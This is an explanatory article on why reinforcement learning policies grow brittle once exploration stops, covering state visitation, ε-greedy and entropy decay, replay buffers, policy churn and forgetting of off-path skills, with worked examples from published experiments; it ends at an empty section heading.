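# Why reinforcement learning policies become brittle once exploration stops

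## How a reinforcement learning agent makes its own training data

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns to act by trying things out and collecting rewards. Engineers use it to train game-playing programs, control robots and adjust large language models. Agents trained this way often score very well on the task they practised, then fail after a seemingly trivial disturbance, such as a different starting square, a slip or a push. One common explanation is that an agent learns from the situations its own behaviour leads it into. Once it stops experimenting and settles on one way of acting, it keeps encountering the same few situations and has little data about how to act in others.

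### A world of three squares

Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives an example with three squares in a column, an exit above the top square and another below the bottom one. The agent's *state* is the square it stands on, and its *actions* are up and down. Leaving by the lower exit earns a *reward* of 1, and every other move earns 0. An *episode* is one run from a starting square to an exit.

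A *policy* π is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state, either by specifying one action or by giving each action a probability. The *return* is the sum of the rewards from some moment on, with each successive reward multiplied by another factor of γ, the discount: r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …. With γ at 0.9, an agent that starts in the middle and walks down twice collects 0 and then 1, for a return of 0.9. The *value function* V^π(s) is the expected return from state s under policy π. For the policy "always go down", the bottom, middle and top squares have values of 1, 0.9 and 0.81. Q^π(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following π afterwards.

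Murphy uses the grid to show Q-learning, an algorithm that keeps an estimate of Q for every pair of state and action. After each move, it resets one entry to the reward just received plus γ times the best estimate at the next square. All entries start at 0. After three episodes, the entries for going down are right, but the entry for going up from the middle is still 0. Its true value is 0.73, since an agent that steps up can turn round and walk back down. The entry changes only in the fourth episode, when a random move happens to take the agent up again. If the random moves had stopped one episode earlier, the entry would have stayed wrong permanently. The error would do no harm in this case, because down is the better move anyway.

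### Where the agent spends its time

In supervised learning, the method behind most image classifiers, someone assembles a set of labelled examples before training starts, and the program doesn't change that set during training. Plaat (2020) points out in *Learning to Play* that a reinforcement learning agent generates its own examples by acting, so each example depends on earlier ones and the agent influences what it will learn from next. Plaat warns that this dependency can produce cycles, or trap the agent in a way of acting that is better than similar alternatives but not necessarily the best.

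The *state visitation distribution* describes the examples a given policy produces:

d^π(s) = (1 − γ) Σ γ^t P(s_t = s | π), summed over t = 0, 1, 2, …

P(s_t = s | π) is the probability that the agent is in state s at step t. The factor 1 − γ makes the weights sum to 1. *On Centralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that the result is close to a count of visits, except that later visits carry less weight.

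Suppose every episode in the three-square world starts in the middle. An agent that always goes down has d^π equal to 0.1 for the middle square, 0.09 for the bottom one and exactly 0 for the top one. (The remaining weight belongs to the exit.) If the agent instead goes up with probability q on every square, the top square's share of the weight on the three squares is about 0.47q. That is 24 per cent when q is 0.5, 2.4 per cent when q is 0.05, and zero when q is 0. For the agent that always goes down, the middle and bottom squares are the *usual path*, the states it visits when nothing disturbs it. The top square is an *off-path state*, which the agent could reach in the same environment but never does.

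This matters because many algorithms learn about a state in proportion to how often they visit it. Policy gradient methods adjust the policy step by step in whatever direction raises the expected return. For a policy stored simply as a list of action probabilities, Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues (2019), in *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods*, write the slope that drives the adjustment as

∂V^π / ∂π(a|s) = d^π(s) Q^π(s, a) / (1 − γ).

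If the policy never visits state s, d^π(s) is 0, so the slope is 0 too, no matter how good or bad the action is. For example, suppose one policy goes down from every square, while another goes down from the middle and bottom squares but up from the top square, leaving through the worthless exit. Both earn 0.9 when they start in the middle, so training that always starts there doesn't favor either one.

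The agent's indifference to states off its usual path comes from how training is set up, and the task does not require it. Agarwal and colleagues cite a 1959 theorem of Bellman and Dreyfus, which says that some single policy is optimal from every starting state. A policy can therefore behave well off the path without behaving worse on it, at least when it has the capacity to represent both behaviours. Their guarantees for several basic algorithms depend on how well the starting states used in training cover the states an optimal policy visits. The number of training steps required grows with the largest ratio, over all states, between how often an optimal policy visits a state and how often training starts there.

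### Exploration, and why it usually fades

*Exploration* means acting to learn about the environment, while *exploitation* means acting to get the most return from what the agent already knows. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) treats the trade-off between them as a basic dilemma for any agent that gathers its own data. Plaat gives the example of a newcomer to a neighbourhood who finds one route to the supermarket, memorises it and never tries another. Plaat's point is that the newcomer may miss a shortcut, but they also won't know the side streets if the usual road is closed.

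The simplest way to explore is the ε-greedy rule. With probability 1 − ε the agent takes the action it currently rates best, and with probability ε it picks one at random. If ε stays fixed, the agent keeps trying bad actions long after it has identified them, so Murphy recommends lowering ε towards 0 over time.

A second source is an *entropy bonus*. Policy entropy, −Σ π(a|s) log π(a|s), measures how random the choice of action is in a given state. It is 0 when one action is certain and largest when all are equally likely. Adding a multiple of it to the objective rewards the agent for choosing actions more randomly. Agarwal and colleagues call the general approach common in practice, and they analyse a closely related method that keeps learning from stalling at poor, nearly deterministic policies.

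Where actions are continuous, as with the torque on a robot's joint, programmers usually add random *action noise* to whatever the policy outputs.

Whether exploration shrinks during training depends on the algorithm. ε usually does shrink, as textbooks describe. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used policy gradient method, explores by sampling from its own policy. According to OpenAI's guide to the algorithm, *Proximal Policy Optimization*, that policy typically grows less random during training because each update favours rewards the agent has already found, so no one has to reduce exploration by hand. Action noise often does not decline. Hollenstein, Auddy and colleagues (2022) observe in *Action Noise in Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning* that the papers behind two prominent algorithms, DDPG and TD3, do not mention changing the noise over training. A third algorithm,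 soft actor-critic (SAC), keeps its entropy target constant, and most software libraries have no option for reducing noise. Such agents stop exploring at deployment, when the operator switches the noise off, so their last training data still contain some variation around the usual path.

Practitioners reduce exploration anyway because doing so tends to raise the agent's score. Hollenstein and colleagues ran 14,400 training experiments on six control tasks, varying the type of noise, its size and whether it faded. More noise generally took the agent to more of the state space, but in most of the tasks this wider coverage did not help. Fading noise tended to give better policies than constant noise, with less variation between runs. The type of noise also mattered. In a task where an underpowered car must rock back and forth to climb a hill, two noise settings that earned nearly the same return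 on their own led to very different results, success in some cases and failure in others. All these comparisons measure return on the task the agent trained for, so they don't show how reducing exploration affects the agent when something goes wrong. Even on the training task, an agent that stops exploring too soon may settle for highly suboptimal options, while exploring too long can make learning slow or even impossible, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Software Engineering* (2025).

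### Which experience the learner uses

Algorithms differ in how much past experience they reuse, so two agents that behave identically can still learn from different data. An *on-policy* method such as PPO updates the policy using experience from the current policy, then discards it and collects more. Because the method samples from its own target policy, it may see only a local part of the space, a risk Plaat calls "tunnel vision." An *off-policy* method such as Q-learning can learn from actions chosen by other policies, including earlier versions of its own. In *Breaking Habits*, Suau (2025) expects this wider mix of trajectories to lower the risk that an agent picks up on patterns peculiar to one way of behaving.

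Off-policy methods usually store past transitions (state, action, reward, next state) in a *replay buffer* and sample from it at random for each update. Old transitions remain usable because the equation that defines the best Q values should hold for every transition, however the action was chosen. OpenAI's *Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient*, a guide to DDPG, advises making the buffer large enough to hold a wide range of experience, because a learner trained only on the newest data will overfit to it. By default, the guide's buffer holds a million transitions and a full training run produces 400,000, so the 10,000 uniformly random actions taken at the start are still in the buffer at the end. In longer runs, new transitions eventually replace the old ones.

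Murphy describes how learning can diverge when an agent combines reused, off-policy data with a neural network and estimates built on other estimates.

An agent can store what it has learned in a table with one entry per state, or per state and action. Plaat's example is a taxi in a five-by-five grid with five possible passenger locations and four destinations, which has 500 states, few enough for any computer to store. An entry changes only when the agent visits it. No table could hold every possible camera image, so for large problems programmers use a neural network, whose weights all states share. The network also produces outputs for states the agent has never visited, and these may be sensible or absurd. Because the weights are shared, an update for one state can change the output for another. *A Survey Analyzing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Korkmaz, 2024) lists the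 inability to explore the whole of a large environment among the root problems that limit generalization, since learning from only a portion of it biases the value function.

### Perturbations and brittleness

A *perturbation* is a change the agent did not choose. It can fall on

- the start state, as when Suau trains an agent that always begins on square 2 of a corridor and considers what happens if it begins on square 6;
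- the action, as when a motor delivers a different force from the one the policy asked for;
- the dynamics, meaning the rules by which actions lead to new states, as when a floor turns icy;
- the observation, as when a sensor adds noise to what the agent sees.

*Brittleness* is a large loss of return, or a rise in failures, after a small perturbation from which a competent policy could recover. If the start in the three-square world moves from the middle to the top, the return of the policy that goes down everywhere drops from 0.9 to 0.81 because the walk is longer. No policy could do better. The return of the policy that goes up from the top square drops from 0.9 to 0, but only the gap between 0.81 and 0 is brittleness. An experiment that reports the raw drop without comparing it to a competent policy's may partly measure how much harder the task became.

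Three different situations are often called "failure to generalize", and they need separate treatment. In one, the agent ends up on a different route through the environment it trained in. Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek (2023), in *Bad Habits*, call success in this case *out-of-trajectory generalization*. They test for it by icing over part of a maze. The ice changes the dynamics, but the slips only push the agent onto trajectories that were already probable in the original maze.

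If the environment changes, with new game levels, physics or rewards, the agent may need behaviour that it could not have learned from any amount of exploration in the old environment. Murphy likewise distinguishes generalizing across states from generalizing across environments.

Inputs altered by an adversary differ from both. In the attacks that Korkmaz surveys, the attacker uses the gradient of the network's training loss to find the small change to the observation that does the most damage. The agent may be on its usual path at the time. Researchers first found such attacks in image classifiers trained on fixed datasets, and Korkmaz attributes part of the problem to deep neural networks themselves. The data an agent makes for itself can therefore hardly be the whole cause of this weakness.

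### The explanation as four claims

Suau and colleagues argue that after an initial phase of trying different actions, agents converge on one policy, the range of trajectories narrows, and the agents experience the same transitions repeatedly. They also propose a mechanism called policy confounding, in which the agent's fixed behaviour creates false correlations between observations and rewards. The full explanation makes four claims, any of which could be false even if the others are true.

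1. The data narrow. As exploration fades, the visitation distribution closes in on the usual path and training draws on little else. Large replay buffers and undiminished action noise both count against this.
2. Competence off the path is missing, because the agent never acquired it or has since lost it. Narrow data do not guarantee this. A network might extend what it learned on the path correctly to the states nearby.
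3. Small deviations reach such states and grow. A policy can be hopeless in places that no ordinary push will ever take it, and it can also blunder once and drift back.
4. Broader data would have prevented the failure. To check this, someone has to train the same kind of agent on wider experience and see whether the brittleness goes away. If it stays, the cause lies somewhere else, perhaps in the network or in what the agent is able to observe.

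## How the data narrow as exploration stops

If an agent always starts in the same state, in an environment with no randomness, and never explores, it repeats one trajectory forever, so the first claim is true by definition in this case. Few training runs meet all these conditions, so it helps to know how quickly the data narrow as exploration fades and what else can keep them broad.

### A path of twenty steps

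Suppose an agent has learned a 20-step path to a goal, and only one of the four actions at each step keeps it on the path. Under the ε-greedy rule, the agent picks a random action with probability ε, and three quarters of those picks are wrong, so the chance of a wrong action at each step is 3ε/4. The chance of leaving the path at least once in an episode is 1 − (1 − 3ε/4)²⁰.

| ε | Episodes that leave the path | Three wrong steps in a row, from a given step | Episodes with three wrong steps in a row |
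|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 79% | 0.0004 | about 1 in 140 |
| 0.01 | 14% | 0.0000004 | about 1 in 130,000 |
| 0 | none | 0 | none |

When ε falls from 0.1 to 0.01, single slips become ten times rarer, but runs of three become a thousand times rarer. An agent that trains for 10,000 episodes at ε = 0.01 still takes about 1,500 wrong steps, but it will most likely never take three in a row. It can therefore have plenty of practice one square off the path and almost none three squares off, well before ε reaches 0.

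The calculation can underestimate how much data the agent collects off the path, because it counts only runs of random mistakes as excursions and assumes that the agent's preferred action off the path always leads straight back. If the agent doesn't yet know the way back, one random mistake can start a long detour, which supplies data about the states where the agent is lost. The agent stops collecting this data too once the random mistakes stop.

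### What a replay buffer preserves

For an off-policy learner, the training data narrow later than the behaviour does. Suppose exploration ends at step 20,000, and a full replay buffer drops its oldest transition for each new one. A buffer of 10,000 transitions is half exploratory at step 25,000 and holds no exploratory data after step 30,000. A buffer of 100,000 fills at step 100,000, when a fifth of its contents are still exploratory, and the last of these leave at step 120,000. A buffer of a million would keep some exploratory data until step 1,020,000.

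Old exploratory data may still cover the wrong places. Early in training, an agent acting randomly mostly stays near its starting point. It seldom reaches the far end of a 20-step path, so the buffer may hold little data about the squares beside the goal.

A stored transition also has no effect until the learner draws it. If the learner draws one transition per step from a full buffer of size m, the chance that it replays a new transition within k steps is 1 − (1 − 1/m)^k (Zhang and Sutton, 2017, *A Deeper Look at Experience Replay*). Over 1,000 steps, that is about 10 per cent for a buffer of 10,000 and 0.1 per cent for a buffer of a million. Rare experience therefore takes longer to influence a learner with a large buffer.

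Zhang and Sutton found that this delay can harm learning. They trained a small neural network to cross a grid world and varied only the size of the buffer. With room for 100 transitions, the agent learned nothing, probably because the network overfitted to recent ones. With 10,000 it learned quickly, and with 100,000 or a million it failed to find the best route. When they replaced the network with a table, the buffer of 100 did best. A million was still the usual size in the deep reinforcement learning work they surveyed, across very different tasks, and they suspect this was more from habit than from tuning. Many agents therefore keep old data for a long time.

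### When the policy and its data chase each other

Santos, Carvalho and colleagues (2021), in *The Impact of Data Distribution on Q-learning with Function Approximation*, built a problem with four states, two of them terminal, where we can track the data and the policy together. Every episode starts in state 1. In that state, action A gives a reward of 100 and usually ends the episode, but 1 per cent of the time it leads to state 2. Action B gives a reward of −10 and always leads to state 2, where A gives −35 and B gives 30. The best policy is A in state 1 and B in state 2, and an agent that follows it reaches state 2 in one of every hundred episodes on average.

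The learner has only three adjustable numbers to represent four values. Its estimate for A in state 2 is always a fixed multiple, such as 1.2, of its estimate for A in state 1. The true values are 100.3 in state 1 and −35 in state 2, so it cannot get both right, and which estimate is less accurate depends on the data. If nearly all the data come from A in state 1, that estimate rises towards 100 and the estimate for state 2 rises with it. The agent then prefers A in state 2 as well, where A is the worse choice.

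Santos and colleagues first trained the learner on fixed datasets. It chose correctly in both states only when the two linked pairs appeared about equally often. When A in state 1 made up more than about 65 per cent of their combined appearances, both choices were wrong, because the learner calculates the value of B in state 1 from its inflated estimate for state 2.

The agent then collected its own data with ε at 0.05 and a buffer that never discarded anything. At first it preferred A in state 1, and the buffer filled with that state-action pair. The estimates rose until, after about 2,500 episodes, B seemed better. The agent switched to B, repeatedly landed in state 2, chose A there and received a low reward. These new data lowered the estimates until A looked better in state 1, and the cycle began again. The unlimited buffer damped the swings because each new batch was a smaller share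 of the whole. Smaller buffers followed the current policy more closely, and both the data and the value estimates swung further.

Even with the unlimited buffer, the agent ended up nearly indifferent between the two actions in state 1 and still wrong in state 2. With completely random behaviour (ε = 1), it learned the right action only in state 1. It learned the right action in both states when trained on all four state-action pairs in equal proportion, so the proportions of the data mattered here as well as their breadth. The problem depends on the learner being too small for its task, and a table with four entries would not have it. Santos and colleagues argue that the same problem can occur in larger tasks, wherever a learner wrongly links states on a good trajectory with states beside it.

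They also trained networks large enough to represent the right answer, on fixed datasets from six environments. Ordinary deep Q-learning did poorly when the data came from a nearly perfect policy with little randomness. It improved with more randomness, then got worse in some environments when the data became so random that they contained little reward. Including every state-action pair at least once helped substantially, because each Q-learning update relies on the highest estimate at the next state, which may otherwise belong to an action with no data. Conservative Q-learning, which lowers its estimates for under-represented actions, did well on the narrow data. All these learners worked offline, so they couldn't try an overrated action and find out that it was bad. An agent that is still acting in its environment can, so the results probably exaggerate its difficulty.

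### Why a policy gradient agent stops trying the rejected action

A policy gradient agent needs no schedule to reduce its exploration, and an example with one state and two actions is enough to show why. Let the better action earn Δ more than the other. The policy has a single parameter θ and picks the better action with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), the two-action form of the *softmax* function, which turns preferences into probabilities. The slope of the expected reward J is

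dJ/dθ = Δ p(1 − p),

and the slope of the policy entropy H is

dH/dθ = −θ p(1 − p).

An average update moves θ by η times the first slope, where η is the learning rate. To a first approximation, entropy therefore changes by

−η Δ θ p²(1 − p)².

Once p is above one half, θ is positive and the average update lowers entropy. If the agent starts out favouring the worse action, θ is negative, and entropy rises until the two actions are equally likely, then falls. In *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning*, a paper on language models, Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues (2026) derive the general result that entropy falls when the actions that do better than average are already the likely ones. However, *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports only weak correlations between measured entropy changes and the quantity that should govern them in theory,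 possibly because the theory assumes a simpler optimizer than the one in use.

The factor p(1 − p) also slows learning, because it falls from 0.25 when the actions are equally likely to about 0.01 when p is 0.99. Under the average update, the probability of the rejected action eventually shrinks roughly as 1/(ηΔt) after t updates. With η at 0.1 and Δ at 1, the agent tries the rejected action about two dozen times between updates 1,000 and 10,000, and about two dozen more times over the next 90,000 updates.

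This does little harm if the agent was right to reject the action, but if it was wrong, the same small factor slows the correction. In a simulation in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020), an agent with a bad initial policy spent about eight million iterations close to a policy that almost always chose an inferior action. An entropy bonus helped the agent escape much faster.

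Some faster methods can settle permanently on a worse action. The *natural policy gradient*, a forerunner of PPO, rescales each update so that learning doesn't slow down as the policy becomes more certain. In *Beyond variance reduction*, Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020) tested it on two actions with fixed rewards of 1 and 0. They subtracted a baseline of −1 from each reward, so even the worse action had a positive adjusted reward and became more likely whenever the agent tried it. They ran 100 agents at each of three step sizes, and 5, 14 and 22 per cent settled on the worse action, from the smallest step size to the largest. Chung and colleagues call this a vicious cycle between sampling and updating, and they prove that sampling every action often enough breaks it. A baseline between the two rewards would also have prevented the failure in this example.

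*Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization* (Mei, Dai and colleagues, 2021) explains the difference by considering an agent that happens to draw the same action every time. Under the plain policy gradient, the chance of drawing any other action after t steps falls like 1/t. The sum of 1/t over all steps is infinite, so another action is certain to turn up eventually. Under the natural gradient, the chance falls exponentially, so the sum is finite and the agent may never try another action again. *Small steps no more* (2025) proves that, with one state and no tied rewards, the plain method eventually finds the best action at any constant learning rate. However, this guarantee assumes unlimited training, and real training often ends long before the rejected action has been tried many more times.

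In an environment with many states, the slope also includes the factor d^π(s), which measures how often the agent visits state s. A policy stored as a table therefore loses entropy mainly in states the agent visits often, and may stay close to its random starting point elsewhere. A neural network shares weights across states, so its policy can become nearly deterministic even in states the agent has rarely visited.

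### Breadth that nobody planned

The environment can push an agent off its path even when ε = 0. If wind blew the agent in the 20-step example off course with probability 0.075 at each step, 79 per cent of episodes would leave the path. Santos and colleagues review a theoretical bound on learning error that depends on the ratio between how probable a next state can be and its share of the data. Noisier dynamics improve this ratio by spreading the probability over more next states. But an agent still learns only about the kinds of disturbance its environment produces, so one trained in wind might never encounter a locked door.

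Varied starting states keep some variety in the data whatever the policy does. The visitation probability d^π(s) is always at least (1 − γ) times the probability of starting in s, because that starting probability is the first term in the sum that defines d^π(s). In games, an opponent whose play varies can also broaden the data. Two deterministic players who always begin from the same position will play the same game every time.

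A less obvious source is the learning process itself. In *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*, Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022) studied how often a Q-learning agent's preferred action changes. They trained two kinds of agent on 15 Atari games and compared each network with a copy one update older, on states drawn from the replay buffer. A single update changed the preferred action in about 9 per cent of states for one agent, DoubleDQN, and 6 per cent for the other, R2D2. When they asked more than 50 practitioners how many updates it would take to change 10 per cent, the median guess was 1,000. Late in training, each update still changed the preferred action in about 5 per cent of states, even when the score had stopped moving.

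Schaul and colleagues then tested whether this *policy churn* works as exploration. They trained DoubleDQN with ε at its usual 0.01 and with ε at 0 after a short initial period of random play. In many games the agent did about as well without the random actions. They also had the agent act with an older copy of its network, refreshed only once every 7,500 updates, so that its behaviour changed far less often. This sometimes hurt performance, and when they also set ε to 0, performance collapsed in most games. Churn was evidently producing much of the variety in the agent's behaviour. A changed network may also repeat its new choice for several steps, whereas an ε-greedy agent usually returns to its preferred action after a random one. Churn could therefore take the agent further from its usual path than isolated random actions do, although Schaul and colleagues expected this and did not measure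 it.

R2D2 was less robust, and its exploration seemed to suffer in about half the games without random actions. Schaul and colleagues point out that R2D2 goes through on the order of ten thousand different networks in its lifetime, compared with ten million for DoubleDQN, partly because it learns from much larger batches.

*Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect* (2024) defines churn as unexpected changes in a network's outputs for states outside the batch it has just trained on. Churn seems to come from noisy updates to weights that all states share, and it dropped sharply when Schaul and colleagues froze every layer except the last. Churn broadens an agent's experience, but it can also disturb what the agent had learned about off-path states.

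Churn may give a converged agent little practice at recovering from trouble. In Catch, a small game in which a paddle must meet a falling ball, Schaul and colleagues found that well after convergence, most churn occurred in states where the choice of action made no difference, such as when the ball was still high up. The critical actions changed less and less often. In the Atari game Pong, churn eventually seemed to fade once the agent had converged and ε was 0. In a preliminary test of another type of agent, churn fell to zero along with the learning rate. Churn also ends when training does, because the network no longer changes.

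### Random actions and varied states

A random policy and broad data can each occur without the other. In a long corridor, an agent that picks left or right at random has the highest possible policy entropy but will usually be within 20 squares of its starting point after 100 steps, while an agent that always goes right has a policy entropy of 0 and visits 100 new squares. A deterministic agent can also see a wide range of states if its starting points vary, and choosing at random between two doors into the same room does not broaden the data.

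The corresponding measure for states is *state entropy*, which is high when an agent spreads its visits evenly across states. In *Marginalized State Distribution Entropy Regularization in Policy Optimization* (2019), agents with a bonus for state entropy covered more of a grid world than agents with a bonus for policy entropy alone. *Retry Policy Gradients in Continuous Action Spaces* (2026) measures both entropies for ReMAC, a method whose claimed benefits concern the policy's randomness. It pooled 50,500 visited states from each training run and found no consistent gain in state entropy over SAC. The paper leaves open whether ReMAC widens coverage at all, and suggests that tasks with rare rewards would be a better test.

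## Skills never learned and skills forgotten

A converged policy can act badly off the usual path because the agent never learned what to do there, or because it learned and then forgot. Distinguishing the two requires testing the agent from off-path states at intervals during training, not only at the end. If the scores never rise, the agent never had the skill, and if they rise and later fall, it has probably lost it. The return on the usual path isn't enough to tell which happened. Sanati, Lee and colleagues (2025) point out in *Forgetting is Everywhere* that a learner can lose relevant knowledge with no immediate change in performance.

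Wołczyk, Cupiał and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem*, ran this kind of test in NetHack, a dungeon game. Their network had already learned from the recorded play of a rule-based program, but it rarely got beyond the first level on its own. While they trained it further by reinforcement learning, they repeatedly started it from points where the program had first reached level 4 and averaged its return over 200 episodes. This average fell soon after the new training began. The agent played almost entirely on the first level during training, so its new data contained little about the others.

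### A grid world with a second starting corner

Jiang, Kolter and Raileanu (2023), in *On the Importance of Exploration for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents in a five-by-five grid, using a table with one entry for each square and action. Every training episode began in one corner, (0, 0), and the goal was in an adjacent corner, (4, 0). Reaching the goal gave a reward of 2 and ended the episode, while every other move gave −0.04. A move into the boundary left the agent where it was. At test time only the start changed, to (0, 4), the corner diagonally opposite the goal. The best route takes four moves from the training start, for a total reward of 1.88, and eight moves from the test start, for a total of 1.72.

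Jiang and colleagues compared two versions of Q-learning. One used the ε-greedy rule. The other used an uncertainty bonus, choosing the action with the highest value of

Q(s, a) + c √(log t / N(s, a)),

where t is the number of steps so far, N(s, a) is how often the agent has tried action a in state s, and c sets the size of the bonus. The bonus is largest for actions the agent has seldom tried, so it keeps drawing the agent back to them. For each version, they tried ten settings and ran each setting 100 times for 1,000 episodes.

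Both versions quickly learned the best route from the training start. From the test start, the agents with the bonus found the best route with almost no variation between runs. The ε-greedy agents did much worse and varied widely, even though Jiang and colleagues picked the value of ε that scored best from the test start, which was 0.9, the highest they tried.

The agents failed because they hadn't learned enough about the far side of the grid. The end of exploration can't explain the failure, since an agent with ε at 0.9 still explores on most steps. Neural networks and forgetting can't explain it either, because the agents stored what they learned in a table, and training on other states can't overwrite a table entry.

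Jiang and colleagues explain this with an existing theoretical result about Q-learning. The number of steps that guarantees accurate values everywhere grows in proportion to 1/μ_min, where μ_min is the share of time the agent spends on its least visited state-action pair. Every episode starts in the same corner, so squares far from it get fewer updates. The best route from that corner uses only one edge of the grid, so an agent can behave perfectly in training long before the rest of its value table is accurate.

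The learning settings probably widened the gap. The learning rate, which sets how far each visit moves an entry towards its new target, was 0.05/√t. By step 10,000, a visit moved an entry only 0.05 per cent of the way, so halving an error took more than a thousand visits. Q-learning also passes reward information back only one step per update. Jiang and colleagues tested two methods that update along a whole trajectory at once. Both did better from the test start than ε-greedy Q-learning but worse than the agents with the bonus. An agent can therefore lack a skill even in states it has visited, because the reward hasn't yet affected the entries for those states.

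A second experiment used wind instead of a new starting point. On a seven-by-seven grid, the agent always began at (0, 3) and headed for (4, 2). It trained in calm conditions, but in testing a gust had a 40 per cent chance of blowing it two squares off course. The results followed the same pattern, although every method did worse and varied more because of the random gusts. This is closer to everyday brittleness. During calm training, the agent could have learned to reach the goal from the other squares.

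The five-by-five grid also shows how a falling test score might mislead. An agent that moves at random needs an average of about 107 moves to get from the test start to the goal. With the experiment's limit of 250 moves, it usually arrives, and its average return is about −2. A deterministic agent that keeps walking into a wall gets −10. If testers let the agent act randomly early in training and less randomly later, the score could drop from −2 to −10 even if the agent never learned anything it could forget. Jiang and colleagues avoided this problem by making every agent deterministic at test time.

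### How a neural network loses a skill

*Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines catastrophic forgetting as the loss of previously acquired knowledge when a model learns something new. Researchers usually study it by training an agent on one task and then switching to another. *Assessing Robustness to Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports clear forgetting in all three types of agent it tested. However, an agent can also cause a similar switch while the task stays the same, because its training data change as its behaviour settles.

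de Bruin, Kober and colleagues (2018), in *Experience Selection in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Control*, watched this happen with a simulated pendulum. The pendulum starts hanging down, and a motor has to swing it upright and balance it there. The motor is too weak to lift it directly, so the agent must first swing it one way to build up momentum. Clockwise and anticlockwise swings work equally well. Each episode lasted four seconds, with 50 decisions per second, and the replay buffer held the latest 50 episodes. Exploration noise fell steadily until episode 500, when it reached 10 per cent of its original size.

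They used DDPG, which trains two neural networks: a *critic* that estimates Q and an *actor* that serves as the policy. Each update shifts the actor's actions slightly in the direction that most steeply increases the critic's estimate. The actor can therefore only be as good as the critic's estimates around the states it trains on.

de Bruin and colleagues show the two networks at three points in one training run:

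- At episode 100, the buffer still covered much of the range of states and actions. The policy could swing the pendulum up and balance it in both directions, although it preferred one.
- By episode 390, the agent had used the same preferred direction for about 300 episodes. The buffer held mostly that one trajectory, and updates that refined it had wiped out the swing in the other direction.
- By episode 507, the preferred direction had flipped several times in quick succession. The policy had deteriorated so far that it could no longer balance the pendulum at all.

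At episode 390, the agent clearly lost a skill it had already learned. Every update changes weights that all states share, and the buffer no longer contained the data that would have corrected the damage on the other side. The later collapse also required the preferred direction to flip, which took the agent into a region where the critic had not trained for a long time. The critic's poor estimates there misdirected the actor. The buffer's contents also changed quickly, which can itself destabilize training.

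de Bruin and colleagues chose this run and these episodes to illustrate the effect, so the run can't show how common it is. Their averages over 50 runs point the same way, though. Agents that trained on recent data got worse as exploration declined. Agents that kept everything, and more often replayed the transitions they had predicted badly, very reliably found a nearly optimal policy.

That comparison changes both what the agent keeps and how it samples from what it has kept. De Bruin and colleagues ran a further experiment to isolate the effect of the data's variety. Before storing a transition, they sometimes replaced its state or its action with a random one, then used the true equations of the pendulum to compute the next state and reward. They varied the fraction of these *synthetic samples* from none to all, with buffers of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 transitions.

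On the pendulum, replacing some of the data with samples that had a random state or a random action made learning much more stable, especially with smaller buffers. This is good evidence that narrow data caused the instability, since the algorithm and the task stayed the same. It is weaker evidence about brittleness, because the score was the average reward over the last 100 training episodes, which all began with the pendulum hanging down. The experiment did not test whether the agent could recover from a push.

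The same group had already found in *The importance of experience replay database composition in deep reinforcement learning* (2015) that training could fail when the samples covered too narrow a range. They stressed the value of including negative experiences, which are far from what a good policy would do.

### Forgetting a disaster by avoiding it

An agent that learns to avoid an accident also stops collecting data about it. *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2016) illustrates the possible consequences with a small game called Adventure Seeker. The player stands on a hill that slopes up to the right, at a position between 0 and 1. Each turn, the player moves 0.01 left or right, plus random noise, and earns a reward equal to the position. The game ends if the player falls off either end. Players start between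 0.25 and 0.75, so one who always goes right falls off after about 25 to 75 turns.

The agent can solve the game with a simple rule, going right below some threshold and left above it. A deep Q-network (DQN), which is Q-learning with a neural network, quickly learned a good policy and avoided falling, but with more training it went right every time. In Cart-Pole, where the agent must keep a pole balanced on a moving cart, the DQN also kept having accidents, eventually at a constant rate.

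Lipton and colleagues attribute this to forgetting. Once the agent stays away from the edge, transitions from near it make up a shrinking share of its training data. Even if the agent discards no data, 1,000 such transitions from early in training make up only 0.1 per cent of its experience after a million steps. Meanwhile, it keeps learning that higher positions bring more reward, and the network can extend that pattern past the edge, whereas a table would not because it stores each state's value separately.

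Lipton and colleagues replayed accidents more often and found no improvement over the ordinary DQN. This complicates the explanation that the agent fails because accidents have become rare in its data, since replaying them more often should then help. They suggest that the agent needs to learn about the whole danger zone leading up to an accident, not only the accident.

Their solution, *intrinsic fear*, trains a second network to predict whether an accident is near. Half of this network's training samples come from a store of dangerous states, so these states never become rare in its training. The agent then learns as if entering a state carried a penalty proportional to the predicted danger. In Adventure Seeker, all the agents with intrinsic fear stopped falling off within 14 runs. But the penalty was as large as 40, in a game where a turn earns at most 1, so it changed the task as well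 as preserving the agent's memory of danger. The experiment can't separate these two effects. In the Atari game Seaquest, intrinsic fear raised the score but left the rate of accidents about the same.

*Trial without Error* (2017) provides a cleaner test of forgetting, using an agent that had learned to play Pong while an overseer blocked any catastrophic action it attempted. The agent used A3C, an on-policy method that chooses actions at random according to the policy's probabilities. It kept attempting catastrophic actions, which could have been due to either forgetting or unlucky random choices. Making the agent always choose its most probable action did not lower the rate of attempts, but setting the learning rate to zero did. This strongly suggests that continued learning was undoing what the agent had learned.

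In the same experiment, an ordinary A3C agent that had already mastered the game kept changing its probability of taking a catastrophic action, from about one in a billion to 0.3. When training ends, the policy stops changing, and this probability stays at whatever value it had then. Two copies of an agent, saved a short time apart, could therefore have similar scores and very different chances of making the same mistake.

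### Bursting in adaptive control

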